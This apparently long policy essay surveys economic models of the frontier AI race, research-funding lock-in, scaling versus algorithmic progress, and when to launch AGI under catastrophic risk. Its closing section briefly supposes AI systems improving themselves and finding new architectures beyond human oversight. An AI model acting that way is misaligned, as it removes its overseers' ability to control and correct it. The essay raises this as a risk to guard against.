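### What the numbers rest on

The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three firms come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. The forecasting group gave these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

Gan assumed that racing firms put 50% of their computing power into research, then solved for the strength of the contest, κ, that would make them do so. This value isn't a measurement either, because it shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race, not whether the real contest is that strong. The fitted κ implies that a firm with a one-year lead over two equal rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

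That sounds plausible, but the results are very sensitive to how much speed matters. If speed mattered half as much, the takeoff would last 29 months and the risk would be 49%. If it mattered twice as much, the takeoff would last 15 months and the risk would be 81%. With a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, racing firms would not choose a 50% share at any value of κ.

The model leaves out customer revenue, which matters here too because firms under the common rule devote about 95% of their computing power to customers for almost six years.

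### When shared ruin drops out of the calculation

Firms in the takeoff model have some reason to slow down, but in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, even the risk of an enormous catastrophe doesn't make anyone slow down.

The paper's model comes from real options theory, which treats a possible investment as a right that its owner can use now or later. Greater uncertainty normally makes waiting more valuable, because the owner may learn something that prevents an expensive mistake. In *The Suicide Region*, an early draft of the paper, Tan (2025) asked why the United States and China were speeding up AI investment when the uncertainty was so great.

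Two players, which could be states or firms, decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability q the system is safe and produces a value A, of which the other player gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player D. Safety research raises q over time. The expected payoffs are:

- Deploying first: (1 − S)qA − (1 − q)D − I
- Letting the rival deploy: SqA − (1 − q)D

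A player deploys as soon as going first is at least as good as letting the rival go first. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − q)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out. The player therefore deploys once A reaches I / ((1 − 2S)q), however large D is.

Suppose I is 10, q is 80%, D is 500 and the second player gets nothing. Each player deploys once AGI is worth 12.5, although the first to deploy doesn't break even until AGI is worth 137.5. The paper calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If the catastrophe is twice as bad (D is 1,000), the players still deploy at 12.5, but the break-even value rises to 262.5, so more deployments have an expected loss.

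Nuclear deterrence differs from the AGI race because a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The damage from a war then counts only against striking first, so greater expected damage makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, holding back offers no protection if the rival deploys anyway.

The same reasoning explains why a warning incident, a serious but survivable accident, might not stop the race. The accident may convince both players that D is larger than they thought, but D does not affect when they deploy. If each believes that its own system is safer, the accident could even make them deploy sooner. In the example, a player who thinks the rival's system is only 79% safe deploys at 6.25 instead of 12.5, to keep the rival from going first. If an accident then doubles the player's estimate of D, the player deploys at any value above zero.

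This conclusion is too strong for accidents in general. Developers may learn from an accident that their systems fail more often than they thought, which lowers q. If q fell from 80% to 40%, the deployment value would double to 25, because the prize would be harder to win. An accident could also lead governments to change the payoffs, which the paper acknowledges would matter.

More importantly, the cancellation works only if the rival would deploy at the same moment, since a rival that deployed later would have done more safety research and its system would be less dangerous. Even a small delay by the rival makes the size of the disaster matter again. If a player expects the rival to wait until q reaches 81%, it deploys at 18.75 instead of 12.5, and at 25 if D doubles. The paper discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm is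 large enough, and replies that the players in that model choose before the race has begun. But firms in a race can still respond to one another, so this reply is decisive only if nothing a firm does could change its rival's timing.

### The liability that would make waiting worthwhile

A penalty that falls only on the player who deploys doesn't cancel out. If that player owes an extra amount L after a disaster, it deploys once A reaches (I + (1 − q)L) / ((1 − 2S)q). When the winner takes everything, setting L to 2D delays deployment until the two players' combined expected gain is no longer negative. L is twice D because the disaster hurts both players. In the example, L would be 1,000 and the players would deploy once A reached 262.5. An L of 500 would still raise that threshold from 12.5 to 137.5.

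Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so the paper proposes that developers put up the money in advance, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. A developer would lose the money if it deployed without independent safety certification, even if no disaster followed.

This changes the amount, because under the formula the developer pays only if the system fails. In the example, a guaranteed loss of 200 would have the same effect as a 20% chance of losing 1,000. Either figure would be impossibly large for a global catastrophe, as the paper acknowledges for its own threshold of 2D. For accidents that people could survive and put a price on, the formula gives regulators a usable target.

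Sharing AGI's value would also work, but the second player's share would have to be large, about 48% in the example.

### When danger restrains firms

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about danger. In their model, two firms advance at full speed until they choose to stop for good. The danger comes from pushing the technology further, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes past the point where another step would add more risk than profit, even with the rival standing still. A firm can safely stop there because it knows its rival will then want to stop too.

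With one set of the paper's illustrative numbers, a firm whose rival never started developing would stop after about 1.9 units of development. Two competing firms would stop at 3.5 at the latest, so rivalry could account for up to 45% of their development. Doubling the danger lowers that upper limit to 1.7. Danger still affects when competing firms stop because one firm's decision to stop changes what the other does.

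The result depends on firms being able to observe and trust each other. Both may race until there is a disaster if a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, or if each thinks the other is probably a fanatic that will never stop. Better monitoring can backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm is then tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same economists let firms pause and resume, and they include the profits that firms earn along the way. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and disaster becomes possible when the most capable system gets ahead of it. "Pacing" means staying level with safety. The outcome depends on how the danger of racing compares with the extra profit growth it brings:

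- If the danger is smaller than the extra growth that both firms get by racing together, they race. Lasting restraint is impossible, and both firms prefer the race anyway.
- If the danger is larger than that but smaller than the growth one firm would give up by slowing while its rival raced, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If the danger is larger still, a firm gains by slowing even against a rival that keeps racing, so endless racing is no longer stable.

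In one of their examples from the middle range, each of two equal firms has a present value of 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. A firm that starts slightly ahead, slows down while its rival races, and resumes once the rival catches up gets 0.340. Each firm has reason to do whatever it expects the other to do, whether that is racing or pacing. This is a coordination problem, which is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma.

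Faster safety progress and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm that can hide its progress builds up a lead before its rival responds. If safety research has already fallen far behind, the leading firm may keep racing despite the danger, because safety research would take too long to catch up.

### Where the models disagree

In all of these models, a bigger reward for being ahead makes firms go faster. In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms also race harder when the danger is low, and would then hurry even if they could coordinate. None of the models includes harm to outsiders, so a pace that suits the firms could still be far too fast for everyone else.

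Papers differ on whether danger slows a race, which depends on whether a firm's own restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a case where it doesn't, because an equally dangerous rival would deploy at the same moment. Restraint does lower the risk if each firm's haste adds its own danger, and lowers it more if rivals slow down in response. Leading American developers are months apart and their systems could fail independently, so the paper's case looks extreme. It comes closest to holding for a developer who is convinced that a reckless rival is about to deploy.

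The models also differ on whether voluntary restraint works. In Gan's model, a pledge to slow down fails because each firm would gain by breaking it, and one firm that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. But those firms fix their research share for the entire takeoff, so none can respond to a broken pledge. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can respond, and the threat of a renewed race keeps them cooperating if the danger is high enough and they can see each other's progress in time.

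## The case that funding is locked into one kind of AI

In a race model, AI is usually one technology, and the question is how fast firms will build it. Some critics of the industry worry more about what firms build. François Chollet, the creator of the neural-network library Keras, said in a 2024 interview that large language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He thought the field had progressed faster around 2015, with about a thousandth as many people, because they were trying more ideas. Richard Sutton has complained that money for basic research is hard to find. In 2024 LeCun advised students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on language models, since large companies were already handling that work.

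All three favour other approaches and would gain if funders spread their money more widely. But economists had explained how markets could produce this pattern long before language models existed.

### Increasing returns

Some technologies improve as more people adopt them. Users find the faults, suppliers make compatible parts and workers learn the skills, so each adoption makes the technology more attractive to the next adopter. Economists call this increasing returns.

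*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models two technologies that compete for users and become more valuable with each adoption. Users arrive in random order, and half naturally prefer each technology. Suppose that a natural preference is worth 5 and that each earlier adoption adds 1 to a technology's value. If chance gives one technology a lead of six users, even people who naturally prefer the other will choose the leader. Every later user then does the same, a result called lock-in that can happen without anyone making a mistake.

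The winner may also be the worse technology. In another invented example, all users have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with each adoption. Technology B is worth only 8 to its first user but gains 3 with each adoption. The first user picks A, and so does everyone after that. By the eleventh user, A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 38 if the first ten users had chosen it. If new users began choosing B at that point, the first four would lose 12, 9, 6 and 3, the fifth would break even, and the rest would gain. A small subsidy would therefore achieve nothing, but one totalling just over 30 would move the whole market to B.

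Nobody owns either technology in Arthur's model. An investor who owned B could pay the 30 and recover it from later users, so lock-in should be weaker where inventors can raise capital and protect their ideas. In AI, that protection is doubtful because latecomers can copy much of what a pioneer discovers.

Nuclear power is a documented precedent for this kind of lock-in. Most power reactors use ordinary ("light") water to cool the core. Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), notes that people consider this design inferior to others, and traces its dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. By the time electricity companies were buying reactors, light water had a long head start.

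Acemoglu (2011) points out in *Diversity and Technological Progress* that even several cases in which more varied investment would have paid off don't show that it was the better bet at the time.

### Chips, software and benchmarks

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) similarly argues that an AI research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

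Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at matrix multiplication, the core operation of a neural network. In the 2000s researchers found that graphics processing units (GPUs), which chip makers had developed for video games and film animation, were much better at it. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

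Each part of the industry has since adapted to the others. Customers buy products that run on neural networks, which gives chip makers a safe market. When Hooker wrote, a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so it was worth making only if demand would last more than three years. Chip makers therefore designed for operations that existing products already used. Programmers tune their software to those chips, and students learn the software that employers use. Researchers benefit from all this earlier spending if they work on neural networks, but not if they try something very different.

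Capsule networks show how existing hardware can hold back a new design. These image-recognition networks were meant to fix some weaknesses of the standard design, and they ran reasonably well on ordinary processors. They performed far worse on GPUs and Google's own AI chips, because their unusual operations did not suit hardware specialised for matrix multiplication. Nobody knows whether they would have become important with more suitable chips, and Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to test.

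*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the worry to transformers. If chips become more specialised for them, developers may neglect text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it in steps. This example is less clear-cut, since many text diffusion models contain a transformer and run on the same chips.

Benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare models, can also protect an established method. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a new method competes with rivals that have had years of tuning, and its inventors must repeat much of that work before anyone can make a fair comparison. In machine translation, researchers had proposed neural approaches by 1997, but statistical methods stayed ahead until about 2014, when the chips, data and training techniques for neural networks had matured.

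Benchmarks may put careful development at a particular disadvantage. Lotfi and colleagues argue that tests of intelligent behaviour have right answers that don't depend on who is judging, whereas people have to agree on what counts as "aligned" or "interpretable" before they can measure it. Work on these properties is therefore harder to reward in a field that judges research by benchmark scores. They propose long-term funding and protected venues for research that can't yet be compared directly.

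### Why competing firms crowd into the same research

Increasing returns help a leading method stay ahead. Competition can also draw too many researchers to the most promising problem, even if each inventor receives the full social value of a discovery.

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, show this with a model of researchers choosing among unsolved problems. In their simplest example, a researcher working alone has a 37.5% chance of solving a problem. Two researchers working on the same problem have only a 50% chance between them, because some of their effort is duplicated. Suppose two labs face these odds, and one problem is worth 30 and the other 18 (values invented to make the effect easy to see).

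| Choice | Expected value for the first lab | Expected value for the second lab | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work on the problem worth 30 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| The second lab moves to the problem worth 18 | 11.25 | 6.75 | 18 |

If the second lab moved, the total would rise by a fifth. But that lab would lose 0.75 while its rival would gain 3.75, so both stay where they are.

A valuable problem that nobody solves this year will still be there next year, so society can often wait and spread its researchers across more problems. A single lab is less willing to wait because a rival may solve the problem first, and this makes the crowding worse. Hopenhayn and Squintani estimate that a better allocation could raise the value of research by up to about 20% when researchers stay with one problem, and they think the losses can be much larger when researchers move from problem to problem. Patents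 don't correct the crowding because they reward solutions, and the crowding happens while the problem is still open to everyone.

The result depends on labs duplicating each other's work. If a second lab doubled the chance of success, both labs should work on the more valuable problem. Frontier developers probably do repeat a good deal of each other's research, since they train similar models and keep many of their methods secret, but how much they repeat is unknown. The model also leaves out benefits such as lower prices for customers.

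Acemoglu gives another reason firms neglect technologies that might matter later. Someone who improves today's technology can sell the improvement immediately, while someone who improves an alternative has to wait until the market wants it, and by then another inventor may have a better version.

In Acemoglu's simplest model, improving today's technology can be worth 11 times as much to the inventor as improving the alternative, but only 2.4 times as much to society, which also benefits from what later inventors add. These figures assume a 50% chance that the alternative will replace today's technology in the next period, an 80% chance that someone else will improve on any invention before then, and that each improvement raises quality by half.

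Researchers partly correct this bias when they choose unfashionable problems out of enjoyment or unusual optimism rather than for money. Acemoglu finds that such people can raise economic growth by working on technologies that the market neglects. Chollet, Sutton and LeCun may therefore be doing useful work even if they are wrong about language models.

The bias is hard to correct through policy. The economists Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus find that competing firms race towards easy projects (abstract reprinted on the blog Marginal Revolution, 2017). Common policies such as patents and prizes can leave society worse off than no policy, because a good policy would have to account for inventions that nobody has made.

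### What publication records show

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) searched an archive of 1.84 million preprints, papers posted before peer review, and identified about 100,000 on AI. They used software to sort the wording of the abstracts into more than 500 topics, then measured how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how different the topics were. On most of their measures, diversity rose sharply after 2012, as deep learning took off, and stagnated from 2017. The number of papers was growing rapidly at the time, and 60% of them appeared after 2018.

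Klinger and colleagues also compared papers that had a company author with papers that did not, using equal samples of 1,000. The company papers covered a narrower range of topics on every measure. They also received about twice as many citations, even after adjustment for topic and year. Companies concentrated on computer vision, language, online advertising and the hardware for deep learning, and did less work on health, symbolic methods, law and ethics. But they did relatively more work than universities on adversarial attacks, a safety topic concerned with inputs designed to fool a model.

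The comparison between individual organisations is less convincing. Klinger and colleagues examined 188 organisations with many AI papers and ran 18 versions of the analysis. Companies' research was narrower than that of other organisations in 15 of them, but only five of those differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. The organisations with the narrowest research for their size and type appeared to include MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, as well as Google and Microsoft.

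These results are dated, since the data end in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. They also can't show whether corporate money caused the stagnation. Most of the measures are relative, so they can fall even while work on alternatives grows. If a field grows tenfold while the share of researchers working on alternatives halves, five times as many people work on alternatives. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures may underestimate the range of ideas for this reason.

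*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with a company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Companies' share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Thompson told the MIT Sloan School of Management that the cost of deep learning was pricing academics out.

That could have made research more varied if universities had turned to cheaper methods that companies ignored. Some may have, since Klinger and colleagues suggest that smaller institutions help preserve diversity. But elite American universities work closely with companies and have similarly narrow interests.

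More recent evidence is thin. Lotfi and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis of 41 million papers, which found that AI tools increase individual researchers' output but narrow the range of subjects that researchers study collectively. It covers the use of AI in the natural sciences, so it is weak evidence about the variety of research on AI itself.

### What researchers expected from scaling

Concentrating funding on scaling looks like a poor bet if most experts expect it to fall short, as they apparently did in March 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025), along with a survey of 475 people. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a researcher's online notes, reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Respondents also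 prioritized systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI, by 77% to 23%.

Academics made up 67% of the sample and company employees 19%, so the survey mostly reflects the views of people who could not train the largest models. They had less to gain from defending scaling, but also less direct experience of it.

The weaknesses that the report listed in current systems included long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events and causal reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Some of this has dated quickly. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and models have proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades. Lotfi and colleagues write that the leading benchmarks had largely saturated by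 mid-2026, with the best models scoring close to the maximum.

This progress doesn't settle whether scaling alone will be enough, because developers have also changed their methods, particularly by using more reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer before answering. If those changes count as scaling current approaches, the respondents probably underestimated what scaling could do. If they count as new ideas, the respondents may still be right, but the field produced those ideas despite the concentration of money. Either way, the progress since 2025 weakens the complaint that the field has invested in the wrong approach.

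### Lock-in or simply the best method?

Investors, chip makers and students would also concentrate on neural networks if these were the best way to build AI, as Sutton's own "bitter lesson" about the power of computation might suggest. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* acknowledges that this concentration might make research more efficient by keeping people out of dead ends. It still recommends more variety, on the grounds that investors don't normally put everything into one asset, particularly one with known weaknesses. This reasoning supports funding some alternatives, but it doesn't settle how much they should receive.

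One way to tell lock-in from merit is to check whether separate communities adopt the same method. In Arthur's model, a different method could easily have won, so independent groups should often choose differently. Researchers in vision, speech and translation had their own methods and benchmarks, but all three groups moved to deep learning in the 2010s. Translation researchers did so even though their tools favoured statistical methods. This is evidence of merit, but it is not conclusive because all three groups depended on the same GPUs.

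The history of AI also shows that a favoured method can lose its position. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most researchers used symbolic methods, in which people write knowledge and rules into a program. The programming languages of the time suited this work, and Japan's government-backed Fifth Generation project designed computers for it. Neural networks still became the dominant method, about three decades after researchers had most of the pieces, by Hooker's count. So far, lock-in in AI has caused a long delay but not a permanent one. A new method would face far more specialised hardware and software today, but investors looking for the next breakthrough also have much more capital.

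A more direct test would compare how quickly different architectures improve as researchers give them more computing power. If an alternative starts behind but improves faster, like technology B in the example, the market may be undervaluing it. If it stays behind at every scale, concentrating funding looks sensible. Researchers would need to tune both methods equally well and compare them by number of arithmetic operations as well as by cost. An alternative that learned more per operation but ran slowly on GPUs would be a good candidate for a method held back by the hardware lottery. These tests are expensive, and researchers working on the alternatives that most need them have the least money to run them.

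Even if scaling is the best method, the next dollar might still do more good elsewhere. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, too many labs work on the same problem even though it is the most valuable one. To find out whether this is happening in AI, funders would have to support alternatives on a serious scale and see what they got for the money. Private investors have begun to do so by backing researchers who reject current architectures.

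Governments could run the same experiment, but Klinger and colleagues expect them to struggle because officials also prefer technologies that promise quick economic results. Officials also know less about unconventional research than the people seeking funding for it, and most public research budgets are small compared with those of the large technology companies.

None of these tests would show that the neglected methods are safer. Lock-in can keep out dangerous alternatives as well as safe ones, and Marblestone's warning about systems that learn only from reward applies to some of the leading candidates. Safety research also has increasing returns. Researchers have spent years developing tests and interpretability tools for current architectures, and switching to a very different design would make some of that work useless.

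## The case for putting the money into current architectures

Neural networks may attract most of the money because they have worked better than anything else. If so, funders are choosing on merit, and the alternatives are short of money because they have achieved less.

### The bitter lesson

Supporters of scaling often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), even though Sutton himself favours other approaches. He looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computing power beat methods that exploit human knowledge. He attributes this to the falling price of computing. If computing power were fixed, researchers could improve a system only by building in more knowledge. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computing power becomes available, and hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make that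 power harder to use.

The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. According to Sutton, all these cases follow the same pattern, in which built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off and the breakthrough comes from search and learning on a larger scale.

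The scaling hypothesis holds that scaling will keep making today's kind of neural network more capable, perhaps all the way to AGI. Its supporters point to pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A developer can train several small models, plot their loss against computing power and extend the curve to predict the loss of a model that costs a hundred times as much, before paying for it.

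Sutton's essay does not establish the scaling hypothesis. It favours any method that keeps improving with more computing power, and it lists only cases that support its argument. Sutton also wants agents that can make discoveries as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have discovered. A language model that starts from human writing is arguably the second kind of agent, so investors in Ineffable Intelligence could cite the essay as easily as investors in OpenAI.

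### What investors are buying

Martin Casado, a technology investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Bitter Economics* (2025) that AI companies can turn large amounts of capital into working products in a way that ordinary software companies could not. Too much money usually harms a young software company, because larger engineering projects are more complex and extra staff can slow them down. An AI company can spend the money on chips and data while keeping its team small. Casado thinks investors will mainly ask whether there are enough data and chips to solve a problem, and whether the solution will be useful enough to recover the cost.

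A return on scaling current architectures doesn't depend on anyone making a discovery. Suppose, using invented figures, that a scaling project costs 100 and will return 130 in two years, while a search for a new architecture costs 100 and has a 10% chance of returning 2,000 in ten years. The search has the higher expected return, at 200, but at a discount rate of 10% it is worth only 77 today, compared with 107 for the scaling project. An investor with many such bets could tolerate the risk, but the wait makes the search a losing investment. Even if any payoff came within two years, the search would be hard to fund with debt, because a lender would lose its money nine times out of ten and earn the same interest however valuable the discovery was.

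Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) concludes from the company's expansion that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing power.

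A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes much the same case as Casado and adds that larger AI companies have nearly three times as much revenue per employee as other technology companies. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI companies spend heavily on chips and could have high revenue per employee even if they were losing money.

Casado's firm profits when the companies it backs grow, so he has a financial interest in this argument. He also acknowledges that the pattern may last only until the industry hits "the next wall of complexity".

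AI systems kept improving in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July, the programmer Jarred Sumner described moving the Bun software project, about 535,000 lines of code, to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, the best agent produced work of professional standard 2.5% of the time in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

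In all three cases, somebody could check the result. Casado cites the researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that AI best suits problems that are hard to specify but possible to verify. It is much harder to verify that a model will behave well in untested situations. Developers can therefore turn money into capability more predictably than into safety, and success at profitable tasks does not show that anyone understands the system that performs them.

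### How much of the progress comes from scale

Much of the progress in AI has come from making better use of chips, not just buying more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the size of this effect. Because benchmarks saturate, old and new models are rarely tested on the same ones. The paper therefore uses a statistical model to put the abilities of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on a single scale, then compares each model's ability with the computing power used to train it. According to Epoch AI's summary, developers need about six times less computing power each year to train a model to the same capability.

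At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 arithmetic operations this year will take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year. If developers also quadrupled training compute every year, the combined annual gain would be 24-fold, and better methods would account for slightly more than half of it on a logarithmic scale. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum essay, puts the share of AI progress that comes from algorithms at perhaps 60% or 80%.

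Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also gives algorithms most of the credit. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The forum user backslashN adds in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this figure includes reinforcement learning.

The 10^26 operations needed for such a model would cost roughly $140 million, if a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. That is less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter. Most of that spending must go to other things, such as serving customers, running experiments and training the largest models.

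Developers have also made models more capable without improving their pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3, a model with more reinforcement learning, but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The test conditions varied, so small differences in score mean little.

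Loss can also start falling faster without a matching speedup in capability. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of capability have not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why. The smooth loss curve that makes a training run easy to finance therefore only partly predicts what the finished model will be able to do.

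Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of public model designs and datasets released each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient, a combined gain of less than 2 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60 times a year. That estimate tracks the model that reaches a capability with the least training compute, often after a model trained with more compute has reached it, and it includes gains from training after pretraining.

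Patel and Han's low figure may partly reflect the size of their models. They used at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, and many improvements help only at scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a new design that raises efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and 4 in a large one. A real example is the transformer, whose advantage over the design it replaced grows with model size, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

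Scale and ideas are hard to separate because developers need a lot of computing power to find out which ideas work in large models, and good ideas make additional computing power more valuable. Defenders of current funding can reasonably say that it already pays for discovery. Critics can reply that it pays mainly for discoveries that improve neural networks and suit existing chips, as the theory of lock-in predicts.

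### What waiting costs

If AGI would do a great deal of good, people who die before it arrives will miss the benefits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing, and that about 170,000 people die every day.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers an AI that each year raises consumption by a fraction g but has a chance δ of killing everyone. The expected loss from another year of use is δ times v, where v is the value of a year of life divided by a person's annual consumption. Society should therefore keep using the AI until v reaches g/δ. In the United States v is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and annual consumption is around $40,000. This ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them while their lives become more valuable.

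With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, g/δ is 10, so society should start using the AI. When it should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, a standard assumption under which the value falls slowly, society should stop after 40 years, when v reaches 10. By then consumption has grown 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is one in three. If the value falls somewhat faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), society should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5, so society should not start. Jones made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is to them.

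Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than greater wealth does. In a second model with a one-time risk and the same coefficient of 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%. But if the AI that brings 10% growth also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises to 29%.

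Bostrom compares how launching superintelligence now and never launching it would affect life expectancy. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

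Few people propose never building AGI, so it is more useful to ask how long to wait. Under Bostrom's assumptions, a person has a 2.5% chance of dying from ordinary causes during each year of waiting. Someone who dies waiting loses the longer life AGI could bring only if the launch would have succeeded. Another year is therefore worth waiting for if it lowers the risk of catastrophe, x, by more than roughly 2.5% × (1 − x). If the risk is 50%, it must fall by more than about 1.25 percentage points.

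If the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, the same assumptions give these delays:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The optimal delay is short when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and also when it is very fast, because the danger soon becomes small. With a starting risk of 50%, it could be anything from zero to more than nine years, depending on how fast safety research reduces the risk, which nobody knows. Jones acknowledges that his paper leaves out the option of waiting until the risk falls. Houlden (2024) extends Jones's model to include pauses, and some of them are worthwhile in results from a corrected version of the code.

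In his paper, Bostrom often favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the system they are about to deploy. A developer in a close race may be unable to pause, and without the pause the case for hurrying to AGI is much weaker. Bostrom also thinks that if anti-ageing treatments were on the way without AGI, it might make sense to wait as long as 50 years.

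These calculations count only people alive now. Bostrom notes that if future generations also count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it reduces the risk of extinction. Jones finds that caring more about the future can instead raise the acceptable risk, because future people would also enjoy longer lives. But he compares using AI with never using it. If humanity can have the same benefits a few years later at a lower risk, future generations lose very little by the delay.

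Investors don't make any of these calculations. A developer's expected profit leaves out the danger to other people and most of the value of the lives that AGI might save. The amount of money going into AI is therefore weak evidence about whether society would gain from a slower pace.

### Whether the familiar system is the safer one

Some writers on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, favor speeding up deep learning for safety reasons. If work on current architectures slowed down, a different approach might reach AGI first, and researchers would have had much less time to learn how it fails. Marblestone's warning about systems that learn only from reward supports this view, as does Bostrom's claim that safety research speeds up once the real system exists. If AGI turns out to be a more capable version of today's models, that research is already under way.

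The argument depends on today's systems staying familiar as they improve, but developers are already changing them. A growing part of their ability comes from reinforcement learning, which makes them more like the systems that worry Marblestone. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards even more reinforcement learning and create new safety risks.

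Faster progress on current architectures could also bring the unfamiliar successor sooner. Models that are good at AI research can look for new architectures as well as improve their own, and may find one before people know how to control it. Kaplan himself writes that uncertainty about alignment makes it essential to keep AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers set limits on capability and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

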